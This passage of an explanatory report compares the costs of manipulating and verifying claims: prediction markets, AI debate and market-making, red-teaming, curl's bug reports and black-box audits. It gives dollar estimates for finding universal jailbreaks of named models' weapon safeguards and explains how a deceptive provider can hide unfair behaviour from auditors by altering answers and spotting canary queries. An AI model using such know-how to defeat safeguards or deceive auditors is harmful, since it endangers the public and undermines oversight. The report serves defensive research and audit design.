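3. The market model updates its prediction, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
4. A person reads all the arguments and answers the question. Developers train the market model to predict that answer.

After training, developers discard the adversary and ask the market model their questions. The hope is that misleading arguments have no lasting effect, because the adversary can move the prediction again by exposing them. One model argues for both sides, so neither side has a larger budget. However, this doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. If the adversary can't find the flaw in its own argument, it can't move the prediction back, and the market model will correctly predict that the person stays fooled.

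The adversary must also care only about its next argument. Suppose the person is asked how many of 100 coins landed heads and assumes that half of the unseen coins did. Revealing one coin shifts the person's estimate by half a head. An adversary that wanted to move the estimate as much as possible over the whole exchange could reveal the coins one by one, and would lose its reward if the market model learned to give the right total immediately.

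Debate also makes better use of a judge with limited abilities than market making does. Suppose a person who can add only two numbers at a time wants the sum of a thousand. In a debate, about ten rounds of halving narrow the dispute to one number. In market making, the person has no reason to believe a claim about half the list, so the adversary needs close to a thousand arguments. It could use fewer by citing the market model's predictions for each half. This works if every answer depends on simpler ones that a person can eventually check. Otherwise, errors can support each other, as when wrong answers to 8 − 5 and 2 + 5 are each used to justify the other.

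Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a simplified version with 16 language models on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. The same model played both market maker and trader for up to ten rounds, without being trained for either role. From the market maker's first answer to its last, accuracy rose by an average of 6 to 10 percentage points for the Qwen models, but the averages for the GPT and Llama models ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 5. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. Some of the gains may come from having another chance to answer. The study assumed that both sides acted in good faith and did not test deceptive traders. The models also had no money at stake, so the experiment can't show how much capital an honest trader needs.

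A trader can mislead without lying by leaving out context. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, consider a seller whose pay depends on how useful the buyer finds a piece of information after reading it. Suppose the buyer thinks an event has a 10% chance. The seller knows one fact that would raise this to 40%, and another that would then lower it to 20%. If the buyer values forecasts with a logarithmic score, the first fact alone seems about seven times as valuable as the two together, so the seller has a reason to hide the second.

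Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose letting other sellers offer information about whether the first fact is worth buying, then information about those offers, and so on to a fixed depth. An AI agent reads the offers for the buyer, keeps only what it buys, and can use each purchase in later decisions. For example, a buyer who learns that raw legumes are toxic might settle for less healthy rice, unless the agent also remembers that boiling removes the toxins. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh proved that a buyer who doesn't yet know what will be on offer would prefer this protocol to any other that relies only on purchased information. They have built a server that runs it, but they acknowledge that their related method for training AI models is still imperfect. Somebody still has to find the missing context, and every extra level gives the agent more to read.

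### What it costs to move a price

A market with few traders needs someone who is always willing to trade. An automated market maker does this by quoting prices from a formula. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, build on the best-known formula, the logarithmic market scoring rule. If traders hold y yes shares and n no shares, then

C = b·ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

and each purchase costs as much as it adds to C. The price of a yes share is e^(y/b) divided by the sum in brackets. The liquidity, b, determines how much money it takes to move the price. On a yes-or-no question that starts at even odds, the market's sponsor can lose at most b·ln 2.

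Suppose b is $100, the true probability is 0.5 and the price starts there. A manipulator pushes the price to 0.9 by buying about 220 yes shares (100·ln 9). An honest trader then buys the same number of no shares to bring it back to 0.5.

| Trade | Cost | Profit if the claim is true | Profit if the claim is false | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulator, 0.5 to 0.9 | $161 | $59 | −$161 | −$51 |
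| Honest trader, 0.9 to 0.5 | $59 | −$59 | $161 | $51 |

The honest side needs only 37% as much capital as the manipulator, and on average it earns exactly what the manipulator loses. More generally, if the true probability is p and the price is r, correcting the price earns an average of

b·[p·ln(p/r) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))]

The economists Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in 2009 that manipulators can make prices more accurate because they increase the reward for informed trading. At a price of 0.5, a trader who can find out in advance whether the claim is true could earn up to $69. At 0.9, the trader could earn up to $230 if the claim is false and $11 if it is true, or $120 on average. By moving the price to 0.9, the manipulator adds $51 to the amount the trader can afford to spend on research.

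That may not be enough. A trader whose research shows only that the odds are even earns $51 from the correction, so research that costs more than that is not worth doing. Traders also don't know in advance which prices are wrong. If manipulators have distorted one price in ten, investigating a price at random earns about $5 on average, so traders face the verifier's dilemma again.

Traders must also tie up their money until the market settles. If settlement is a year away and they could earn 6% elsewhere, a no share with an even chance of paying $1 is worth buying only below $0.47, so correction stops when the yes price reaches 0.53. Risk aversion leaves a larger error. Economists often model a cautious trader as maximising the average logarithm of their wealth. Such a trader with $1,000 would bring the price down from 0.9 only to 0.55, and one with $200 would stop at 0.66.

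The manipulator may have something to gain outside the market. A developer whose product needs a favourable safety forecast might accept a $51 loss to get one. Honest traders can correct the price and make the developer pay again to distort it, but only if they act before anyone relies on the distorted price.

All these calculations assume that the market eventually pays out according to the truth. If a question never settles, a share is worth only what another trader will pay for it, and someone who knows the truth has no dependable way to profit from that knowledge.

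### Deliberate pushes in real markets

Small distortions attract especially little correction. In the same example, a push from 0.5 to 0.55 costs $10.54. Undoing it takes $9.53 and earns $0.50 on average. Correcting a push eight times as large, from 0.5 to 0.9, earns about 100 times as much.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested small price manipulations on Manifold, a platform with around 10,000 active users, who traded in a play currency they could convert into charitable donations. The researchers randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups, raising the price by 5 percentage points in one, lowering it by 5 points in another and leaving the third alone.

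| Time after the push | Remaining gap, percentage points | Share of the gap corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 44% |

Some of the 60-day correction came from markets that had already settled. Without them, the gap was 5.9 points.

Markets with more traders recovered faster. Those with at least the median number of traders corrected 33% of the gap in a week, compared with 17% for the rest. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, corrected 47%, compared with 23% for the others, although this difference was weakly significant. Traders who can see an outside estimate have less reason to treat the manipulated price as information.

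Traders could earn very little by correcting these prices. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market where a push would have cost more than 200 units of the play currency, or $2. Under Manifold's pricing rule, undoing a $2 push from even odds would earn about ten cents on average. They also ran a smaller experiment in 110 markets where traders could exchange the currency for dollars. They moved each price by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. Other traders again reversed much of the change, but the raised prices stayed higher on average than the lowered ones throughout the days the researchers tracked.

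A 1998 study by Colin Camerer found faster recovery. He placed large racetrack bets and later cancelled them, and their effects seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes. Horse races settle quickly, and regular bettors may largely agree about what the odds should be. Oversight questions are more like the Manifold markets, since they can stay open for months and few people may know enough to tell that a price is wrong.

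Larger markets take more money to move. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, analysed 173.7 million trades on Polymarket, a platform where people bet real money. They estimated how many dollars of one-sided trading usually accompany a price change. The median for a five-point move was $21,773, and category medians ranged from $6,800 for culture to $110,183 for sports. These figures cover only the 43% of contracts in which trading had a measurable effect on the price.

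They also estimated the cost of getting a distorted price into the news. Moving one of the least prominent markets by five points took about $5,000, and 0.55% of such moves were followed by a news citation within a week. For the most prominent markets, the figures were $57,000 and 6.9%. Dividing the cost of a move by the citation rate gives $0.7 million to $1 million per cited move at every level of prominence. The price moves may not have caused the citations, because the same event can move a price and attract reporters.

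Ibrahim and Zaki stress that these sums are amounts traded, not losses. A manipulator who later sells the shares gets much of the money back and can reuse it. If Polymarket behaved like the market maker in the example, a manipulator who pushed the price five points from a correct 0.5 would lose only about 5% of the money spent. The median move would then cost around $1,000, and a million dollars of pushes would cost less than $50,000.

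*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with 100 well-informed traders and one wealthy trader, or whale, who always valued a contract 10 points too high. The whale needed about 40% of all the money in the market to cause a meaningful price error, or roughly 67 times as much as the average of the other traders. In a simplified version of the model, the price error equals the whale's share of the capital multiplied by the whale's own error, so a 40% share produces an error of 4 points.

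This makes the 40% threshold less reassuring. If the true probability is 0.5 and the whale trades as if the claim were certain, the same formula gives a 5-point error with only 10% of the capital. Holding the price at 0.9 would take 80%, four times what all the other traders have combined. Honest traders in the simulation also receive a free, fresh and fairly accurate signal of the truth at every step. Smart and colleagues found that moderate herding, where traders adjust their beliefs towards the market price, did little to slow recovery. When traders relied entirely on the price, errors faded more slowly and the price oscillated.

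### Changing the outcome instead of the price

A manipulator who can influence how a market settles doesn't need to outspend the other traders in that market. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) studied a Polymarket contract, launched in February 2026, that paid $1 if Bitcoin rose over a five-minute window. The contract settled on an average of prices from major exchanges, so a trader could buy the contract, then trade Bitcoin just before the window closed to move that average.

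After the launch, net trading on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each window. When the contract was close to even odds, about a quarter of the resulting price change reversed within the next ten seconds, as one would expect if the trades carried no information. Dai and colleagues flagged the tenth of windows with the most unusual bursts of trading. In those windows, a side with at least a 90% chance of winning lost 34% of the time when the burst went against it. In normal windows, such favourites lost 1% of the time.

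Over two months, 821 of the contract's roughly 243,000 accounts made $8.2 million in the flagged windows, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. The researchers identified these accounts by their profits, so some may have been lucky. But luck is unlikely to explain why the accounts only broke even in the other windows.

In August 2026, Polymarket switched to settling the contract on a 60-second average. A push in the last ten seconds then moved the settlement price by only a sixth as much, and the signs of manipulation largely disappeared. The same test, applied to the 79 days before the change, identified 921 accounts that had made $7.4 million. In the 79 days after it, those accounts made $8,000. Accounts chosen for past success would probably have done worse anyway, but the remaining bursts of trading also stopped deciding outcomes.

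Dai and colleagues conclude that Hanson and Oprea's reassuring result does not hold for contracts like this one. The problem is also serious for market making, where the outcome is a human judge's opinion. The adversary's arguments are meant to change that opinion, so arguments that mislead the judge change the settlement itself.

When many people vote on the answer, an attacker can pose as several of them. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of doing this on Community Notes, X's system for adding crowdsourced corrections to misleading posts. A note appears only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. In simulations with real data, fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold for appearing. Ten accounts at $3 a month each, plus $0.50 for the time spent voting, would cost an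 attacker $30.50 for one note.

The estimate covers only the core scoring method. X has other defences against coordinated voting, and a visible note attracts more ratings, which can remove it again. The most effective remedy in the cost model is letting a random sample of users decide. If each account has a 1% chance of selection, the attacker needs 100 times as many accounts, which would cost about $3,000. X has deployed a version of this that compares a note's overall score with its score among users X asked to rate it.

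Suppose the market in the worked example settled by such a vote, and a manipulator could decide the vote for $30.50. Buying yes shares until the price reaches 0.9 still costs $161, but the shares are now certain to pay $220, which leaves a profit of $28 after the cost of the vote. The honest trader who corrects the price loses all $59. The attack is more profitable when prices are accurate. If honest traders have pushed the price of a false claim down to 0.01, a manipulator who can buy the verdict can make up to $460.

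### Remedies and their costs

A sponsor can make distortion more expensive by subsidising liquidity, which means choosing a larger b and raises every amount in the example proportionally. For a push from 0.5 to 0.9 to lose the manipulator $1 million on average, b must be $1.96 million. The manipulator then needs $3.15 million up front, honest traders need $1.15 million to reverse the push, and the sponsor must be prepared to lose up to $1.36 million. The extra liquidity increases the reward for research and the profit from a corrupted verdict by the same proportion, so it helps only if the settlement is secure.

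Position limits restrict how much each person can bet. Smart and colleagues note that much of the evidence for accurate prediction markets comes from platforms with strict limits, such as $3,500 per market on PredictIt, while newer platforms allow some traders to bet millions. In the example, a $20 limit would force the manipulator to use nine accounts, while three honest traders could undo the push. The first honest trader's $20 would still earn an average of $38 of the available $51, because the cheapest shares sell first. However, limits require identity checks, because a manipulator who can open accounts for free can get around the limit by opening more.

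Evidence markets reward people for showing why a price is wrong. In the design by Hossain and colleagues, traders can submit evidence with or without a bet. Good evidence lowers the liquidity parameter b, and the contributor receives a payment that depends on how uncertain the market is. If evidence lowers b from $100 to $90 when the price is 0.5, its contributor earns $6.93 whatever the outcome. This removes the risk for a cautious contributor, but $6.93 won't pay for much research. A lower b also makes the price easier to move. Pushing it from 0.5 to 0.9 costs half as much when b is $50 as when b is $100.

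If no outside event will settle the market, the evidence can. Once a set number of pieces of evidence have arrived, the market picks an answer at random, with better odds for answers with more support. The randomness limits how much anyone can gain by withholding evidence, but it also produces wrong verdicts. Suppose one trader holds 10% of the evidence, and the designers want withholding it to shift that trader's beliefs about the outcome by at most 0.1 in total. With the randomness their bound requires, an answer that all the evidence supports would beat a single alternative only 73% of the time.

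False or irrelevant evidence needs a separate check. Hossain and colleagues decided against peer prediction because the people checking might have bets of their own. Instead, a language model accepts or rejects each piece of evidence, and anyone can stake money to dispute its decision. An auction gives the right to dispute to the highest bidder, who writes a counter-argument, and the model then evaluates the evidence again. If the model reverses its decision, the challenger gets the stake back with a small reward. Otherwise, the challenger loses the stake.

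This design has been proved to work only under assumptions about reliable verification, and the disputes could still favour wealthy traders over truthful ones. As with bonds, a small reward makes an honest challenge unprofitable unless the judge is very reliable. A dishonest trader could also keep an honest challenger out by winning the auction, then argue badly on purpose. Hossain and colleagues recommend minimum stakes to discourage frivolous disputes and maximum stakes to stop rich traders from dominating them. A maximum makes it easier for an honest challenger to match the top bid, but it also limits how much a saboteur can lose.

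Limiting the market's total stakes protects the verdict more directly, by making it worth less than it costs to corrupt. If a false claim's price can fall to 0.01, a bought verdict is worth up to 4.6 times b. With a vote that costs $30.50 to sway, b must stay below $7, and a trader who learns the answer while the price is 0.5 can earn less than $5. If swaying the vote cost $3,000, b could be about $650 and the trader could earn up to $450. Under this rule, a trader who learns the answer at a price of 0.5 can earn at most 15% of the cost of swaying the vote.

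## Red-teaming: the cost of attacks, defences and false reports

A market's result is safe only while corrupting it costs more than the corrupter would gain. The same comparison applies to safeguards, the measures meant to stop an AI model from helping with weapons or cyberattacks. Developers use red teams, people who attack a system so that its owner can repair it, to test how hard their safeguards are to bypass. The disputed claim is that the safeguards work. A red team that reports a gap is on the honest side, while an attacker who finds the same gap and keeps quiet is on the dishonest side and benefits as long as everyone else believes the claim.

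### One gap or all of them

An attacker can stop at the first method that works, but a red team has to keep looking because closing one gap achieves little if another remains open. The red team also has to give engineers written steps for reproducing each finding, warn the developer before publishing, and test the repair.

In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI tested 1,500 combinations of known attack techniques on four leading models (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The first round took 240,000 prompts. Five people labelled 600 responses to check the automatic grader, outside experts reviewed many of the harmful requests, and the developers received the full results before a redacted version was made public. Running 1,000 of the combinations on the weakest model cost about $3,700. *AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that someone seeking a single method for getting that model's help with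 chemical weapons could expect to pay $102. The testers therefore spent about 36 times as much on access to the model as that attacker would, not counting wages.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, calculate how long it takes to close every gap. Suppose there are N possible attacks, and each round of testing has at least a probability ε of finding any given attack that still works. If every repair succeeds and lasts, the defender has covered all N attacks with probability at least 1 − δ after

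ln(N/δ)/ε

rounds. With 1,000 attacks and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, 95% confidence takes 991 rounds, although a typical attack survives for only about 100. If each round instead turns up one attack at random, possibly one that the defender has already fixed, ε falls to 0.1% and the total rises to about 9,900 rounds. Until the last repair, an attacker needs only one of the attacks that remain.

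The list of attacks also keeps growing, because longer conversations and new tools make new attacks possible. Majumdar and Chavan show that a defender facing an endless list can eventually fix every attack on it without ever having fixed all of them at once. The 67 building blocks in FAR.AI's toolkit combine into more than 100 million variants. A repair that blocks a whole family of attacks reduces the defender's work, but later training can undo repairs, which adds to it.

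### The price of a jailbreak

A universal jailbreak is a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across a whole category of harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the time an expert needed to find one for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes and the second more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. Part of the increase arose because the expert broke the first system with a weakness that was already public, but had to develop a new method for the second. The Institute expects a novice would need far longer.

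Even so, the Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and the jailbroken systems gave answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

FAR.AI measures the attacker's cost in dollars. A jailbreak counts as universal if it works on at least 75% of the test requests for one type of harm. In the table, the average cost is what the researchers spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. The other columns show estimates of what an attacker would spend to find a first universal jailbreak for a particular harm.

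| Model | Average cost | First chemical | First cyber | First biological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 | $102 | $206 | Over $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 | $307 | $581 | Over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,000 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,000 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The estimates for a first jailbreak account for many successes being near-copies of one another, and they include the attacker's own checking. They assume the attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests, then confirms the promising ones on 103 more. On the two weaker models, an attacker who ran the full test on every candidate without screening first would spend roughly 5 to 11 times as much.

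The $14,200 figure reflects how much testing the researchers did and is weak evidence of how strong a safeguard is. If 1,000 random attempts all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such attempts would work. Researchers can convert this kind of bound into a minimum cost, which would rise with further failed attempts. The minimum is the same for Grok's biological safeguards as for everything on Claude Fable 5, so it can't be used to rank them.

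All the figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so someone starting from nothing would spend more. A skilled attacker might spend less. When an experienced red-teamer chose 500 combinations by hand, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok, compared with 63 of 1,000 random ones. This made each attempt 12 times as likely to succeed on Grok, and the increase for Gemini was 26-fold. None of the hand-picked combinations were universal jailbreaks for the two strongest models, but Timm and colleagues didn't test attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which can be more powerful. They also checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct, so some of these jailbreaks may be less useful to an attacker than they appear.

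### What defenders pay

Developers pay for safeguards on every request, including the harmless ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), a paper from Anthropic, tested classifiers, which are separate models that screen what goes into and comes out of the main model. The version suitable for deployment added 23.7% to the computation needed to answer requests and increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. A developer that spent $1 billion a year on answering requests would pay another $237 million. Red-teamers found no full universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours, but they were attacking an earlier version that cost more to run and refused more harmless requests.

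The 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* by Cunningham and colleagues, runs a light check on every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The system used a fortieth of the computation of their baseline classifier and refused 0.05% of real traffic. On a service with 100 million requests a day, that is 50,000 refusals, compared with the 380,000 that the earlier system would have added. If one request in a million is a real attempt to get help with a weapon, there are still about 500 refusals for each attempt.

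Testing the new system took more than 1,700 hours, around 240 times as long as the UK expert spent on the harder of the two jailbreaks. The Institute doesn't name its systems, so this is only a rough comparison. The ratio also overstates the burden on a large developer, which can spread its spending over millions of users and use the same safeguard against every attacker. A more important measure is how much harder an attack becomes for each extra dollar spent on defence. The best-defended systems have improved on that measure, because classifiers have become cheaper to run and the strongest safeguards now take more effort to beat.

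The improvement is clearest for biological misuse. Hand-picked attacks produced ten universal biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, and none of the four models in the table had one. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the automatic grader missed a third of the successful biological attempts that people had identified. At that rate, even an attack that worked every time would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The grader must miss fewer successes for some attacks, since ten reached the threshold on Grok 4.3. The UK Institute's separate tests also point to progress in biology.

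For chemical, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats, the gap has narrowed only at some developers. Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks in these areas as its predecessor. The UK Institute found much less progress outside biology, and even less for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It also found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack, so safeguards won't improve just because models become more capable.

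*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) points out that an attacker refused by one model can try another. If several models could help equally well with a harm, the attacker only has to get past the defences of the least protected one. That costs a few hundred dollars at most, however much the other developers have spent.

### Bug reports at curl

Defenders learn of many gaps through reports from strangers, and someone has to check which are true. In 2025, each report took the curl project between 1.5 and 12 hours of expert time to check.

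The project began paying for vulnerabilities in April 2019. Rewards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of a talk by Stenberg. By the time it ended, the programme had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each. More than 15% of reports were real vulnerabilities in earlier years, but the share fell below 5% in 2025 as machine-written reports increased. If the time needed to check each report stayed the same, the checking needed to find one real vulnerability rose from 10 to 80 hours to at least 30 to 240 hours. At $50 an hour, even 30 hours of checking costs $1,500, more than the average reward.

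The maintainers tried less drastic measures first. They required reporters to declare any use of AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026, they stopped paying for reports.

Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the problem, but it can't explain all of it. Ruby, Node and Rails also paid for bugs, and their report numbers stayed flat or fell slightly while curl's rose. At Stenberg's talk, someone from a project that had never offered rewards described a 600% increase in such reports. Reports to curl dropped in February, but the project had also moved them from HackerOne to GitHub, so we can't tell which change was responsible.

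On 1 March, curl returned to HackerOne without rewards, and this time most of the reports were good. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reported that the volume was about double the 2025 rate and that 15% to 16% of reports were confirmed. Since each report was also at least three times as likely to be right as before, curl was receiving reports of at least six times as many real vulnerabilities. Almost all the reporters now used AI.

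Better AI tools probably explain more of this change than the end of rewards does, because other projects saw the same change at about the same time. The Linux kernel's security list went from two or three reports a week to five to ten a day, and most are now correct, according to a maintainer quoted by Willison (2026). The project had to bring in more maintainers, and it began to receive duplicates every day as different people found the same bug with similar tools. Maintainers learn nothing new from checking these duplicates, even though the reports are correct.

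True reports can also take more work than false ones. After confirming a vulnerability, the curl team has to write a fix, work out which versions are affected and publish an advisory. Stenberg (2026) reported in *The pressure* that by late May the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. At the 2025 checking times, checking alone would take 10 to 84 expert hours a week. The team had seven members in 2025, most of them part-time.

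The maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. No emergency arose that month, though attackers could have been exploiting a flaw undetected. Paying customers still had support, but no worried company signed up for it.

Reports are still arriving in large numbers. October's release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, one of which could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. A researcher at Anthropic found that one with the company's scanner. By November, Stenberg had counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as the reward programme had produced in almost seven years. About another 43% of the year's reports described ordinary bugs. The maintainers now handle minor vulnerabilities in public and dismiss more of the far-fetched ones as ordinary bugs. Fabricated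 reports have mostly stopped, and honest reporters are competing with one another for the maintainers' time.

### What a deposit would do

A refundable deposit makes a reporter pay for being wrong. Suppose a reporter has a probability q of being right, gains v if the maintainers accept the report, and otherwise loses a deposit D. Ignoring the effort of writing it, filing the report is worthwhile if

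q·v > (1 − q)·D

Suppose a junk report has a 1% chance of success and an honest newcomer's report has a 15% chance, close to curl's average. In the last column, the project also refunds the deposit for ordinary bugs, so the newcomer gets it back 58% of the time.

| Gain from an accepted report | Deposit that deters junk | Most a newcomer would risk | Most a newcomer would risk, bugs refunded |
|---|---|---|---|
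| $50 | $0.51 | $9 | $18 |
| $500 | $5 | $88 | $179 |
| $10,000 | $101 | $1,765 | $3,571 |

If both reporters hope for $500, any deposit between $5 and $88 deters the junk reporter but not the newcomer. But the junk reporter may hope for more. Stenberg thinks the $10,000 reward is why every junk report claimed a critical flaw. Deterring someone who hopes for $10,000 takes a deposit of more than $101, which a newcomer hoping for $500 would refuse to pay. Refunding deposits for ordinary bugs solves this, because the newcomer would then pay a deposit of up to $179.

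Without a reward, the newcomer gains only credit and the satisfaction of helping. If those are worth $50, a $20 deposit is too much even when the project refunds it for ordinary bugs. The calculation also assumes that people are indifferent to risk and can spare the money, and both assumptions may be false for newcomers.

Deposits do little to deter sincere but mistaken reports. Someone who thinks a chatbot's false claim has a 50% chance of being right would risk a deposit of up to $500 for a $500 reward. A forfeited $20 deposit also wouldn't cover the maintainers' work, since checking one report costs between $75 and $600 at $50 an hour.

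A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 per report and paying $20 for each real bug. The average curl reporter would lose $7 per report if only vulnerabilities earned the $20, but would gain $1.60 per report if ordinary bugs earned it too.

Maintainers and reporters would also argue about who deserves a refund. In a computation dispute, a program returns the bond, but here the maintainers would have to decide, and reporters already contest their decisions. After curl classed one finding as an ordinary bug, the reporter appealed to MITRE, which oversees the numbering of vulnerabilities. Stenberg had to explain the decision three times between February and June 2026 before MITRE agreed with it. Refunds and international payments would also add work, which is one reason the project decided against charging.

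### Other ways to share the work

Reputation systems don't burden honest regulars, but most reports to curl come from people reporting to the project for the first time. A system strict enough to stop throwaway accounts would therefore also stop many honest newcomers. Users with good records can also file false reports. In December 2023, a HackerOne user with a decent reputation reported a nonexistent memory error in curl. Stenberg read the code three times before asking his first question, and took most of the day to close the case.

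Requiring reporters to include a reproducer, a program that triggers the fault, burdens dishonest reporters more than honest ones. An honest reporter who has seen the fault happen can usually provide one with little extra work, but faking one is hard. Maintainers also need a reproducer to test their fix, and have to write it themselves if the reporter doesn't supply one. However, a reproducer can't show that a fault matters, and most of the faults that Anthropic's scanner reported in November turned out to be ordinary bugs.

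Automated triage already protects curl from bad code contributions, since no person needs to look at a proposed change until it passes around 200 automatic checks. Reports are harder to filter because each one is an argument that something could cause harm. Suppose a filter rejects 90% of worthless reports and wrongly rejects 10% of useful ones. If nine reports in ten are worthless, it cuts the maintainers' workload by 82%. With curl's 2026 mix, in which about 58% of reports describe a real problem, it cuts the workload by only 44% and rejects more reports that are useful. This kind of triage therefore suited the reports curl received in 2025 better than those it receives now.

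Maintainers can also find the bugs first. The curl project ran AI tools on its own code, which led to between 200 and 300 fixes in the eight to ten months before May 2026. Each fix removes a bug that several outsiders might otherwise have reported separately, and that an attacker could have found with the same tools.

AI developers could similarly receive many reports that are true but repetitive. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 across its random and hand-picked sets. If each arrived as a separate report and took 1.5 hours to check, the developer would need 672 hours, even though many exploit the same few weaknesses. Timm and colleagues recommend turning each discovery into a template for future tests, which would let a developer check a fix against a family of jailbreaks at once.

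## Audits: hiding a fault versus finding it

An auditor usually gets its evidence from the company it examines, which can change that evidence if it knows where the auditor will look. In 2025, Reuters reported that Meta had monitored the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to search its advertising library for scams. Meta then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that came up, which spared it the cost of checking ads systematically.

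*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to introduce the weakness of black-box audits. In a black-box audit, the auditor queries a model and estimates some property of it from the answers alone. Most of the theory concerns fairness, often measured as the difference between the shares of two groups that get a favourable answer (demographic parity). If a lending model approves 60% of men and 50% of women, the gap is 10 percentage points. The provider passes if the gap is within an agreed tolerance. A dishonest provider keeps its unfair model and alters some of the answers it gives the auditor.

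### Eight alterations against 149 checks

Suppose the auditor sends 400 queries, half about each group. Each altered answer moves one group's approval rate by 1/200, or half a point, so two alterations hide an excess gap of 1 point and eight hide 4 points. In general, the provider must alter at least

m = (d − ε)·n_min

answers, where d is the true gap, ε is the tolerance and n_min is the number of queries about the smaller group.

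Hiding a fault takes fewer alterations when the group is small. If only 40 of the 400 queries concern a minority, each alteration moves the minority's approval rate by 2.5 points, so eight alterations hide 20 points, compared with 4 points in a group of 200. An honest provider with a fair model can also easily fail by chance, because with 40 queries and a true approval rate of 50%, the measured rate has a standard deviation of about 8 points.

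The auditor can try to catch alterations with canary queries, whose true answers it already knows. If the provider alters any of them, the auditor has caught it. With k canaries among n queries, of which the provider alters m, Godinot and colleagues put the probability of detection at

1 − (1 − q·m/n)^k

Here q is the probability that the provider can't tell a canary from the other queries. If the provider recognises every canary, q is zero, and it can answer the canaries truthfully while altering its answers to the other queries.

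If the provider alters 2% of answers and recognises none of the canaries (q = 1), 50 canaries detect the manipulation 64% of the time, and 95% detection requires 149. If the provider recognises half the canaries, 95% detection requires 299. The formula treats canaries as independent draws, which is accurate for long audits. In the 400-query example, where 2% is eight altered answers, 124 canaries would be enough for 95% detection if the provider recognised none of them.

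Altering an answer takes the provider almost no effort, but for every canary the auditor needs a reliable record of the model's output for ordinary users. The auditor can get one by querying the public service beforehand. Godinot and colleagues also suggest using labels from crowdworkers, but these give the correct answer, which may differ from the model's usual output. One of their test models, which predicts credit card defaults, is right about 82% of the time. An auditor who treated every wrong answer as an alteration would accuse that model's provider even if the provider had altered nothing.

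### Checking answers against private data

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit that uses labelled data to detect manipulation while allowing for honest errors. The auditor collects a labelled dataset for the audit and accuses the provider of manipulation only if the provider's answers disagree with the labels more often than a good model's would. The auditor's expectation of what honest answers look like is called a prior.

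The auditor has to keep its prior private, because a provider that knows the prior can look for a set of answers that is both fair and close enough to the labels. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if such a set exists, the provider can always pass the audit this way. They assume one does, since otherwise the auditor could fail the provider without an audit. They also assume an honest provider's answers always fall within the prior, which rules out false accusations by definition.

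A provider can cheat even when the auditor keeps its prior private. Suppose the auditor tolerates disagreement with its prior on 20% of queries and the provider's real model disagrees on 15%. The provider can then alter 5% of its answers, or 20 out of 400. That hides a gap between groups of 10 percentage points when the groups are equal in size and 50 points when the minority makes up a tenth of the queries. In tests on census data and photographs of celebrities, providers could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points.

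Garcia Bourrée and colleagues then increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 queries. The gap that a provider could hide fell towards zero for only one of the four combinations of model and task they plotted, where the task was to recognise whether a person is smiling. Good models make few mistakes on that task, so the auditor can set a strict limit on disagreement with the labels. On harder tasks, more queries let the auditor measure the disagreement more precisely but don't reduce the amount it has to tolerate. The method also depends on the labels being unequal between the groups. If the labels show no gap, a provider can make its answers fair by moving them closer to the labels, and the auditor can't detect this.

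### Hiding which answers count

Another approach is to stop the provider from learning which answers the auditor will use. Godinot and colleagues do this with private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading an entry in a database without revealing which one. Their oblivious audit has three steps:

1. The auditor and provider agree on a large set of candidate queries.
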